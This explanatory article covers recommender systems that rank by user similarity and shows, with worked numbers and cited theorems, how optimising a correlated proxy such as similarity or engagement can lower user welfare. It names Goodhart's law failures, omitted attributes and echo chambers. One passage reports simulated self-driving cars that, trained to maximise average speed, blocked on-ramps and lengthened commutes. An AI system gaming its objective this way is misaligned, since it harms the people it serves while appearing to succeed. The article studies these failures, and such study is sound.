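# When a recommender maximises similarity between users instead of their welfare

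## How recommenders use similarity between users

A recommender is software that selects and orders items, posts or people for a user when there are too many to inspect. Recommenders fill the front pages of online shops, the home screens of streaming services and most social media feeds, and they suggest contacts on professional networks. Many recommenders find users who resemble a given person and show that person what those users liked. User similarity is the number that measures this resemblance, and a recommender computes it from two people's behaviour, opinions or contacts.

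User similarity is correlated, often strongly, with what a person will value. But the two are different, so a recommender that maximises similarity can leave its users worse off even though its designers meant to serve them. The size of this risk depends on where the system uses similarity.

### Collaborative filtering, step by step

Collaborative filtering means predicting what one user will like from the behaviour of other users. Lü, Medo and colleagues (2012), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the term to the creators of Tapestry, an early recommender whose users had to pool their data to get better suggestions. The method relies on one assumption, which *GroupLens* (1994), a paper describing a system for finding worthwhile articles in internet newsgroups, states as a heuristic: "people who agreed in the past will probably agree again".

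The recommender first records behaviour in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A cell can hold an explicit rating, such as one to five stars, or an implicit signal, such as a purchase, a click or watch time. Nearly all the cells stay empty because nobody uses more than a small fraction of the items in a big catalogue.

It then compares rows. Cosine similarity treats each user's ratings as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per item, and measures the angle between two arrows:

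cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity treats each user's ratings as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It multiplies the two users' ratings item by item, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Because the score ignores the arrows' lengths, someone who rates two films 1 and 2 is a perfect match for someone who rates them 2 and 4.

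When the data are only yes or no, such as whether a user bought a product or watched a film, the Jaccard index is a common alternative. It divides the number of items that both users chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people each watched ten films and had five in common, their Jaccard index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

To predict a rating, the recommender takes the users most similar to the target who have rated the item in question, their "nearest neighbours", and averages their ratings. Nikolakopoulos, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Trust your neighbors*, a survey of these methods, give the usual formula, in which each neighbour's opinion counts in proportion to similarity:

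predicted rating = sum of (similarity × neighbour's rating) / sum of |similarity|

With yes-or-no data, the recommender can add up the similarities of the neighbours who chose the item. With either kind of data, it repeats the calculation for every candidate, sorts the candidates by score and shows the top of the list.

Three invented users are enough to run the whole procedure.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
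|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Cal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

For Ana and Ben, the products over the three shared films add up to 20 + 20 + 1 = 41. Both arrows have length √42, so their similarity is 41/42, about 0.98. For Ana and Cal, the products add up to 18 and the lengths are √42 and √30, so their similarity is about 0.51. The prediction for Ana's rating of the fourth film is (0.98 × 5 + 0.51 × 2) / (0.98 + 0.51), or about 3.97. This is higher than the plain average of Ben's and Cal's ratings, 3.5, because Ben's rating gets more weight.

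Cal's cosine similarity to Ana is 0.51, even though Cal loves the film that Ana hates and dislikes the ones she enjoys. Cal's opinion therefore counts about half as much as Ben's, and in the same direction. Star ratings are always positive, so cosine similarity can't be negative. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues point out that the measure also ignores differences in how generously people rate. A popular remedy, the Pearson correlation, subtracts each user's average rating before comparing. It is about 0.88 for Ana and Ben, and exactly −1 for Ana and Cal.

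The prediction also changes. Suppose the recommender averages each person's ratings over the three shared films, weights neighbours by Pearson correlation, and uses how far each neighbour's rating is from their own average. Cal's lukewarm 2 for the fourth film then counts in the film's favour, and Ana's predicted rating rises by half a star to about 4.47, even though the table of ratings is the same. The Jaccard index would be the same for every pair of people if it counted only which of the first three films each had watched, because all three people would be identical.

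Lü and colleagues write that the field has no first principles from which to derive the right measure of similarity, so designers have to choose one by testing on real data. In the experiments they review, Pearson predicts ratings better than cosine, but measures that use only who chose what can beat Pearson when the table is very sparse. They also describe a correction for thin evidence, which shrinks the similarity of any pair with too few items in common. With a threshold of 30 shared items, Ana and Ben, who share three, would keep a tenth of their score.

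### The same idea in modern systems

Comparing every user with every other takes a lot of computation, because a service with a million users has about 500 billion pairs. Matrix factorisation avoids the comparison by giving each user a short list of numbers and each item a list of the same length, then adjusting both until multiplying them together roughly reproduces the known cells of the table. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan uses the example of videos that are funny, informative or both, and users who like one quality or the other. The algorithm infers such qualities from behaviour alone, without naming them, and can then fill in the empty cells. No step compares Ana with Ben, but if their lists are nearly the same, so are their predicted scores for every film. The method therefore still assumes that people who behaved alike in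 the past will like the same things.

Recommenders can also compare users through learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item as a point in a space, and today a neural network usually computes it from many kinds of data. Google's *Collaborative filtering*, a page of its machine-learning course, describes training as moving similar users, and the items they prefer, closer together in that space. *From Sessions to Serving* (Hu, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example from the website of the software company Autodesk. One network computes an embedding from a visitor's recent and older activity, a second computes one from each page's text, and the system retrieves the pages whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the visitor's. Training adjusts the networks so that a visitor's embedding scores higher with the item that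 visitor engaged with than with the items that other visitors in the same batch engaged with.

Large social platforms use similar designs. The trade publication PPC Land reported in January 2026 that X's published feed code finds candidate posts by searching for post vectors similar to the user's vector, then ranks them with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of specialised models at Meta that learn user embeddings by predicting engagement. Many separate ranking systems reuse these embeddings.

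### Similar users and similar items

Collaborative filtering can also compare items (columns) instead of users (rows). Two items then count as similar when the same people rated them alike, whatever the items contain. In the table above, Ben and Cal gave the second and fourth films identical ratings, so those two films have a similarity of 1. The first film's similarity to the fourth is 0.99, and the third's is 0.55. Weighting Ana's ratings by these similarities gives a prediction of about 3.74 for the fourth film, close to the 3.97 predicted from similar users. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Retrieval Methods in Recommender Systems*, label the user-based method "user-to-user-to-item" and the item-based method "user-to-item-to-item". The cosine in Autodesk's system is neither of these, since it compares a user directly with an item.

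Large shops have tended to compare items rather than users, partly because similarities between items change slowly and partly because they are based on more ratings. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues give an example with 1,000 users, 100 items and 10,000 ratings spread evenly. On average, two users have only one rated item in common, which is too little to judge whether they are alike, while two items have ten raters in common. When items outnumber users, as in a library of research papers, comparing users has the advantage.

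The methods also fail in different ways. Matching by item similarity tends to give a comedy fan more comedies. Matching by user similarity can also suggest a thriller, if someone who shares the fan's taste in comedy loves it. So evidence about recommending similar items may not apply to recommending what similar people like, or to recommending the similar people themselves.

### Three roles of similarity

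In Ana's example, similarity is useful only as a means of predicting her rating. It supplies the weights in the forecast, and the forecast's error can be measured. If she watches the fourth film and gives it a 2, the error is almost two stars. A designer who sees many such errors can switch to Pearson correlation, use fewer neighbours or drop the method.

Similarity can also be *the criterion for ranking*. Suppose a social network suggests people to Ana in order of how much they resemble her, with Ben first and Cal last. The ranking doesn't predict what she would get out of knowing either of them, so there is no prediction error to measure. A feed can work this way too. In Narayanan's diagram of a purely algorithmic feed, a post is more likely to reach a user the closer that user's interests are to the poster's, though he adds that other logics are possible. Such a ranking serves Ana well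 if the people most like her are also the people she would gain most from hearing. That may be true of Ana, but a good record of predicting film ratings is weak evidence for it.

Similarity can also rise as a by-product of recommendation. Suppose two people have each watched ten films, five of them the same, and a recommender leads both to watch the same five new ones. They now have ten films in common out of twenty, so their Jaccard index has risen from 0.33 to 0.5, even though their tastes haven't changed. This is called homogenisation when users' behaviour becomes more alike than their preferences warrant.

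The last part of that definition is hard to measure, because people with the same tastes ought to watch some of the same films. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, address this with a simulation. They pair each simulated user with the user whose representation in the recommender is most similar by cosine, and compute the Jaccard index of what the two consumed. They then subtract the index the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations, made with full knowledge of what benefits each user, and count only the excess as homogenisation.

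The different roles similarity plays in recommenders are easy to confuse. Users' histories may converge even when the system never ranks anything by similarity, and ranking people by similarity may leave their reading habits as varied as before.

### Utility, proxies and engagement

User utility is how much a recommendation benefits the user, and welfare is that benefit summed over time. Chaney and colleagues write the utility of an item as V = P + Q, where P is the part of the benefit that the user can foresee and Q is the part that the user cannot. Without Q, people would already know what to pick and would not need recommenders. The platform knows neither P nor Q. Researchers set both in a simulation, but in the field they must use something observable, such as a survey answer or whether a person found a job, and these measures do not always agree.

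A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of one that is hard to measure. The most common proxy in recommendation is engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, time spent, replies and shares. Narayanan restricts the term to scores that depend only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, and he thinks this is why platforms rely on engagement. A company may want contented users who come back for years, but it has no good way to trace that outcome to the choice of a single post. It can, however, measure engagement with every post immediately. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, counting a video that the user ignores as zero minutes and one that the user abandons after a minute as one.

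Platforms use similarity between users to forecast engagement. Narayanan writes that most large recommenders predict how a user will respond to a post from how similar people responded to similar posts. A typical feed therefore uses the behaviour of similar people as a proxy for what the user will do, and what the user will do as a proxy for what would benefit them. The first proxy can be excellent while the second is poor, and even a proxy that is correlated with utility can lead the recommender to pick the wrong item.

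### Why designers choose it

A careful designer with good intentions could choose to rely on similarity between users. A basic neighbourhood method has one setting to tune, the number of neighbours, and needs no lengthy training. It also needs no description of the items, which helps with music or images, where descriptions are hard to write well and are a poor guide to quality. The method relies instead on the opinions of people who have already tried the items. Its known weakness is new users and new items, which have no history to compare.

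The method often predicts well. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars to anyone who could beat its system's accuracy by 10 per cent. A team did so in 2009. According to Narayanan, all the top contestants used matrix factorisation, a technique that uses only ratings, not genre or the viewer's age or sex.

Recommenders have only modest success at predicting what individual users will engage with. Narayanan puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1 per cent on most platforms and a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. He attributes this to the difficulty of predicting individual behaviour, and says the same algorithms are accurate in the aggregate. Average accuracy also doesn't show which users get the most errors. Li (2023) argues in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* that users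 with uncommon tastes get a disproportionate share.

Li also suggests that the trickiest decision in building a recommender may be what to optimise. The organisers of the Netflix contest made that decision in advance by scoring entries on their error in predicting hidden star ratings. This made the contest a fair test of whether similar behaviour predicts ratings, but it did not measure whether more accurate predictions gave viewers a better evening.

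## How a metric correlated with utility can still choose badly

The Netflix contest measured average error across all predictions, but a user sees only the few items a recommender ranks highest. A metric can correlate strongly with utility across a whole catalogue and still predict it poorly for those few items.

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this wording and adds that later writers have stretched the term until its meaning is no longer clear. Most people know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *On Goodhart's law, with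 an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) takes as its starting point.

Strathern's version is too strong if read literally, because many measures stay useful after someone starts optimising them. How much goes wrong depends on why the metric and utility differ. Two invented examples illustrate this.

### First illustration: a noisy metric

Suppose a recommender scores 1,000 items and shows the one with the highest score. The scores and the items' true utilities each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5.

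The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. If score and utility are both standard normal with a correlation of r, an item with a score of x has an expected utility of r × x. With a correlation of 0.5, the chosen item's expected utility is therefore 0.5 × 3.24, or about 1.62.

A designer who took the score at face value would get, on average, half the utility they expected. The best item in the catalogue has an average utility of about 3.24, the same as the top score, so the recommender delivers only half of what it could. But its choice still beats a random item, which is worth 0 on average, almost nine times in ten. With a million items, the top score rises to about 4.86 and the expected utility to 2.43.

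Among the 1 per cent of items with the highest scores, the correlation between score and utility falls to about 0.18, so the score is a poor guide to which of them is best. Their average utility is still high, at about 1.33. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern benign: the correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but the expected utility keeps rising.

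The disappointment arises because a very high score usually reflects both high utility and a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It suggests a Bayesian correction that discounts each score according to how noisy it is. If all the scores are equally noisy, this corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. The ranking also changes when some scores rest on thin evidence, which is the purpose of shrinking the similarity between users who have few items in common.

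Errors that follow a bell curve do less harm to selection, but real errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common. If a service ranks videos by watch time, for example, the highest score probably belongs to a video that played all night after somebody fell asleep. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in the training of language models, but also proves a result about simple selection. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, raising the cut-off score eventually selects items that are no better on average than random ones. If the errors have light tails and utility has no upper limit, expected utility rises without limit as the cut-off rises.

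In a similar case, with utility confined to a fixed range and heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the expected utility of the selected items rose as selection became stricter, then fell back to the average for the whole catalogue. They suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between the metric and utility, can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, that threshold is the top 14 per cent. For it to fall to 1 per cent, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. A recommender that shows ten items out of 10,000 selects 0.1 per cent, which is below both thresholds.

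Errors in the metric that are independent of utility can't make the selected items worse on average than random ones, however heavy-tailed the errors are, because a better item always has at least as good a chance of clearing the cut-off as a worse one. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors are related to utility. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable items, as they might if the emptiest articles had the most misleading headlines. In that case, stricter selection drives the expected utility of the selected items towards its minimum.

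### Second illustration: a curved relationship

In the second example the metric has no noise. A recommender suggests people to a user and ranks them by their similarity to that user, s, which runs from 0 to 1. The value of a suggestion is 4s(1 − s). Suggesting someone who shares none of the user's interests is worth nothing, and suggesting a near-copy of the user is worth almost nothing, because that person has little new to offer. The best suggestion has s = 0.5 and is worth 1.

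Suppose the candidates' similarities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The correlation between similarity and value is then about 0.93. A random candidate is worth 0.72 on average, while the most similar one, with s close to 0.6, is worth about 0.96. A designer who ran this test would have good reason to be pleased with the metric.

Then a candidate with s = 0.95 joins the service. The recommender ranks this person first, and the suggestion is worth 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, about a quarter of the value of a random pick.

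Rechecking the correlation would not reveal the problem, because with 1,000 candidates, including the new one, it is still about 0.92. Any new candidate with a similarity above roughly 0.76 would make the top choice worse than a random one. If the candidates were spread evenly over the full range from 0 to 1, the correlation would be exactly zero. The original figure of 0.93 was correct for the range it described, but the recommender chose the new candidate from outside that range.

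So a metric with a correlation of 0.5 led to a good choice in the first example, while one with a correlation of 0.93 led to a bad choice in the second. Researchers have measured a similar inverted U on LinkedIn, between the strength of a contact and how much that contact helps in finding a job.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a metric as a correlated proxy only relative to an existing pattern of behaviour, which they call the base policy. One of their tests used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The aim was to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everybody behind them stuck.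 The penalty for commuting time was about 25 times as large as under ordinary driving.

The same paper has a theorem that limits how badly a correlated proxy can mislead:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation under the base policy, and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Suppose the base policy picks one of 1,000 items at random and the new policy always picks the one with the top score. D is then 999. If the top score is 3.24 standard deviations above the average, the formula rules out harm only when the correlation is above about 0.995. Below that, a designer who knows only the correlation, and not the shape of the relationship, can't exclude harm, though harm isn't always likely, as the noise example shows.

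### A metric that leaves something out

In both examples, utility was a single quantity. People usually value several things in a feed, and a metric may cover only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case.

The model's example is a content recommender whose designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of their levels. To reflect finite attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squared levels at 100. At that cap, each further unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the others than the last unit did. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer settles on a proxy made up of ad revenue and engagement quality.

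The table illustrates this set-up with invented numbers. No level can fall below zero, and the feed starts out diverse and healthy but not very engaging. The recommender then raises the two attributes in the proxy. When resources run out, it lowers the other two to free up more.

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
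| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later still | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises by 2 and then falls by almost 6, while the proxy rises throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell saw the same pattern in their own run, and every pair of attributes they tried as a proxy eventually led to a loss of utility.

The general model assumes little about how the recommender works. Utility and resource use both increase continuously with every attribute, each attribute has a floor, and the proxy increases with every attribute it covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, that state has every omitted attribute at its floor. Suppose diversity were still above its floor. The recommender could lower it slightly without lowering the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase ad revenue. This would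 raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

This doesn't yet establish harm, because the omitted attributes might matter very little. The main theorem adds a condition, which later work calls Compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that reach it within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, a big enough move in any direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or is worse than the chosen level. Given some technical requirements, the condition holds if each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

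If Compactness holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also shows that this guarantee fails without Compactness.

The model assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources. That is plausible for screen space, since a slot given to a profitable post can't also go to another, but less obvious for well-being. A post might raise both well-being and engagement, and where the two rise together, optimising engagement need not reduce well-being.

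### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a remedy in which the designer checks the current state at regular intervals and either switches the recommender off or gives it a new proxy. The choice depends on an attribute's sensitivity, which they define as the extra utility from a little more of the attribute divided by the extra resources it uses. They prove that if the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any gain in the proxy close to the current state is also a gain in utility.

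In the table's example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level, so the attributes with the lowest levels are the most sensitive. At the start these are ad revenue and engagement quality, and the designer's proxy is the right one. When all four levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal, utility is at its maximum, and the designer should stop. A designer who doesn't notice until the third row should switch to a proxy made up of diversity and well-being.

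The guarantee needs two further assumptions. The recommender must not be wasteful, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Otherwise it might destroy much diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. The recommender must also change the world slowly compared with how often the designer intervenes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a recommender that can hold all the omitted attributes constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in utility. If the designer also keeps updating the proxy so that it always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes.

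### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the basic model but thinks Compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons.

The theorem predicts harm only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible in a given case. In Neth's example, a world has two good things, happiness and beauty, and the proxy covers only happiness. If both start at 3, maximising happiness lowers their total from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty reaches its floor before the losses outweigh the gains. The same applies to the recommender in the table. If its levels had started at 2, 2, 3 and 3, utility would have risen from 10 to the same final 14.1.

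The other fault is that Compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, every state meets the requirement to reach that level, so the set of states that meet it has no bound. Yet proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1, without changing which states are better than which. The proxy leads to the same bad outcome as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

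Neth replaces it with two conditions about balance. Under Minimal Balance, every state with the highest possible utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it can't reach any of those states. This conclusion is fairly weak, because utility can improve a lot and still fall short of its maximum.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Fully maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The feed in the table meets this condition because its utility started at 18, and with diversity at zero the other three attributes could bring utility to at most 17.3. The poorer feed that started at 10 does not meet it.

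I find this the more useful test for a real service, since

 a designer can apply it without putting a number on utility. It takes only a judgement about which states are better than others: whether a feed with no diversity at all, say, would be worse than today's feed whatever else improved. Neth's results share a limit with the theorem they replace, however. They describe where optimisation ends up and give no indication of how soon the losses begin, and a real platform may stop long before that point.

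Neth also defines two measures of the loss from using a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible utility minus the utility that results from maximising the proxy. Actual proxy loss is current utility minus the utility that results from maximising the proxy. For the feed in the table, the ideal loss is about 5.9 and the actual loss is about 3.9. For the poorer feed, the ideal loss is still 5.9, but the actual loss is −4.1, which means that maximising the proxy raises utility. Measuring and maximising true utility is worthwhile if the resources it requires are worth less than the ideal loss.

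The proxy in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) can include everything people value and still choose badly, because it can weigh those things wrongly. Suppose people value two attributes, a and b, as 2a + b, the proxy scores them as a + 2b, and they share a budget of ten units. The best choice puts all ten units into a and is worth 20 to people, but the proxy is highest when all ten go into b, which is worth 10 to them.

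Neth is sceptical of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to update the proxy. Over time the proxy may have to include any of the attributes, so the designer must be able to measure all of them. Working out the attributes' sensitivities also requires knowing the true utility. A designer who had all this would hardly need a proxy. The version that converges on the best state also relies on Compactness and on holding the omitted attributes constant.

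Neth suggests a more modest alternative, which is to optimise the best available proxy until things start to get worse, then look for a better one. This requires knowing only whether utility is going up or down, but even that can be difficult to tell, because harm may be delayed or have some other cause. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support for restraint. It proves a "Goldilocks' Law", under which a proxy with limited information about what people want can still improve on the status quo if the optimiser's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. A sufficiently capable optimiser with equally limited information causes a catastrophe.

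### Four ways to fail

These results suggest four ways a recommender can go wrong by maximising a proxy: noise, omitted values, curvature and feedback. These four ways partly match the four variants of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish.

A noisy proxy equals utility plus an error unrelated to utility. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure regressional and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It shows up when top-ranked items regularly turn out less valuable than predicted. Better data reduce the problem, and the top choice is usually still good unless the errors have heavy tails.

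When a proxy omits something people value, optimisation takes resources away from what was omitted. Measuring the attributes already in the proxy more precisely doesn't help. A designer can detect the loss only by measuring something else, such as diversity or users' own reports of how they are doing.

Curvature means that more of the proxy is better up to a point and worse beyond it. This is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure, in which selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The designer would have learned nothing about the candidate at 0.95 from a thousand more with similarities below 0.6.

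Feedback means that the recommendations change the relationship between the proxy and utility. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant works this way. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that the wind changes. In recommendation, feedback can come from retraining a system on behaviour it has shaped. It can also come from people who make posts to suit the ranking, which Manheim and Garrabrant would class separately as adversarial.

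El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple case. Each item is a single number, and after each recommendation the user asks for a higher or a lower one. The user's preference drifts towards what the recommender has already shown. The simulation compares 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differ in how far they move after each reply, using a test that gets the user's original preference right but underestimates the drift. The correlation between test scores and true values was 0.8, yet the version with the best test score had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, but they draw the practical lesson that a test on a fixed dataset can't detect this kind of failure, because the data don't change in response to the recommendations.

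## A feed that shows the most similar people first

In the examples so far, the link between similarity and value was an assumption. In *Feed for Good?* (2024), the economists Risco and Lleonart-Anguix derive it for a social media feed from what users want and how a platform earns money. They open with a TikTok video from May 2024, in which a woman compared the comments that she and her boyfriend saw under the same public Instagram post, which showed a girl waiting for a boyfriend who was late back from golf. The woman's top comments called the late boyfriend rude, while her own boyfriend's suggested that the girl find a hobby. The paper works out how this kind of sorting affects people who also use the feed to learn.

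### The model

All users want to know the same fact, θ, because each has a decision that depends on it. In the leading example, θ is how well the Covid vaccine works, and the decision is whether to get vaccinated. Each user has a private signal, s, an impression formed from what they have read and heard. Signals are right on average, but each contains an error with variance σ². People who rely on the same sources make similar errors, and the model defines the similarity of two users as the correlation, ρ, between their errors.

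Suppose the vaccine is 70 per cent effective. Ana thinks the figure is 60. Ben, who read the same articles, thinks it is 61. Cal's sources overstate the figure, and he thinks it is 79.

Each user posts an opinion, m, reads e posts in the order the platform has chosen, and then takes an action, a. The measure of user utility is:

enjoyment = αe − β(s − m)² − (1 − β)D

utility = λ × enjoyment − (1 − λ)(a − θ)²

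The term αe is the pleasure of reading e posts. The next term penalises insincerity more as a user's post departs from what they believe. D is the average squared difference between the user's post and the posts they read, so disagreement is unpleasant too. The weight β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between sincerity and conformity. The last term of the second line is the penalty for acting on a wrong estimate, and λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much enjoyment counts relative to accuracy.

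Users in the model don't choose how long to read. After each post, they keep reading with a probability that rises with their enjoyment so far and doesn't depend on what they have learned. Risco and Lleonart-Anguix liken this to digital addiction and to an extreme form of present bias. Users are naive in this sense, but they think carefully about what to post and how to act. The platform earns money from every post that anyone reads, so it tries to maximise e. It knows how similar any two users are, but not what any of them thinks.

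### Why the platform can only choose the order

In the model, Ana has no reason to shift the opinion she posts towards her audience's, because users start with no idea which values are plausible. Her best guess of anybody else's signal is therefore her own, 60. If the others post honestly, a post of 62 would put her 2 points from her own belief and 2 points from the centre of the opinions she expects to read. Posting d points away from 60 lowers her expected enjoyment by βd² + (1 − β)d² = d², whatever the order of the feed.

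Honest posting by everyone is therefore an equilibrium, because nobody gains by posting dishonestly when everyone else is honest. The platform can't change what people write by rearranging their feeds, so it only decides who reads whom.

When posts are honest, the sincerity penalty is zero and the order of the feed affects enjoyment only through D. To keep Ana reading, the platform should always show her the remaining post with the smallest expected squared disagreement with her own. If everyone's signal is equally precise, this expected squared disagreement is 2σ²(1 − ρ). It is zero for a user whose errors always match Ana's, 2σ² for a stranger whose errors are unrelated to hers, and 4σ² for a user whose errors are always the opposite of hers. The platform therefore maximises engagement by showing the most similar users first. If some users are better informed than others, the ranking also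 favours them, because an accurate stranger is likely to be closer to Ana than an inaccurate one.

Revenue matters here only as the platform's reason for keeping Ana on the site. A charity that ranked people by ρ to bring the like-minded together would produce the same feed, and Ana would learn the same amount from it.

### What happens as the platform grows

Ana enjoys reading Ben's post but learns very little from it. Averaging her opinion with his gives 60.5, which is still almost 10 points too low, while averaging it with Cal's gives 69.5.

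The same effect holds for longer feeds. If Ana combines k opinions, including her own, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the error variance of her best estimate is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The table shows this variance for 30 opinions, in units of σ².

| Correlation between opinions | Expected squared disagreement | Remaining error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
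| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.95, thirty opinions are worth about as much as one.

Risco and Lleonart-Anguix prove that as a platform grows, its results move towards the bottom of this table and then past it. They assume that the correlations between new and existing users can take any value from −1 to 1. The expected number of posts a user reads stays limited, because there is always some chance that the user logs off. With enough users, the platform can fill the feed with posts from near-copies of the reader. The remaining error variance then approaches σ², its starting value, so in the limit the reader learns nothing. A random order would cut the variance to σ²/e after e posts, counting the reader's own.

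With more users, the platform has closer matches to choose from, so people can learn less as the population grows, whereas in classical models of social learning a larger crowd knows more. The decline need not be smooth. When Risco and Lleonart-Anguix simulated a population growing from 30 to 5,000, with each user reading 30 posts, learning under the similarity-first feed rose at some points and fell at others.

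The model produces an echo chamber even though it starts with no groups or parties. If two users each have a correlation above 0.95 with Ana, their correlation with each other must be above 0.805. They are likely to appear in each other's feeds as well as in hers, unless the platform has closer matches for them. Everyone in such a circle reads much the same posts. In the previous section's terms, enjoyment is a proxy that omits accuracy.

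### When the similarity-first feed is still better

Less learning doesn't have to mean less utility, because Ana also dislikes disagreement. On a large platform, a similarity-first feed spares her nearly all of it, while a random feed removes all but 1/e of her error variance. For the same number of posts, the similarity-first feed gives her higher utility if

λ(1 − β)d > (1 − λ)(1 − 1/e)

where d is the average squared disagreement in the random feed, in units of σ². Risco and Lleonart-Anguix prove a condition of this form. If a random feed consists of strangers whose errors are unrelated to Ana's, d is 2. With 30 posts and equal weight on enjoyment and accuracy, the similarity-first feed is then better whenever β is below about 0.52, meaning that conformity matters to her roughly as much as sincerity or more.

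The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and many have responded by bringing back reverse-chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. In the model, this amounts to a random order because a post's time is unrelated to its content. In the paper's numerical example, the similarity-first feed beats the random one for almost every value of λ, and Risco and Lleonart-Anguix conclude that most users are better off with it. However, they chose the example's weights rather than estimating them from real users.

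The model also leaves out any lasting effect of earlier feeds. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which switching to X's algorithmic feed shifted people's opinions, but switching back had no comparable effect.

On a small platform, a reader can even learn more from a feed of more similar people. In an example with four people, the reader's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with Bea's, 0.7 with Carl's and 0.5 with Dina's, and the reader has time for two posts. The similarity-first feed shows Bea and Carl, and leaves an error variance of 0.58 where σ² is 1. A random order that happens to show Carl and Dina leaves 0.68. Bea and Carl both resemble the reader, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.3 with each other, so their posts contain more separate evidence.

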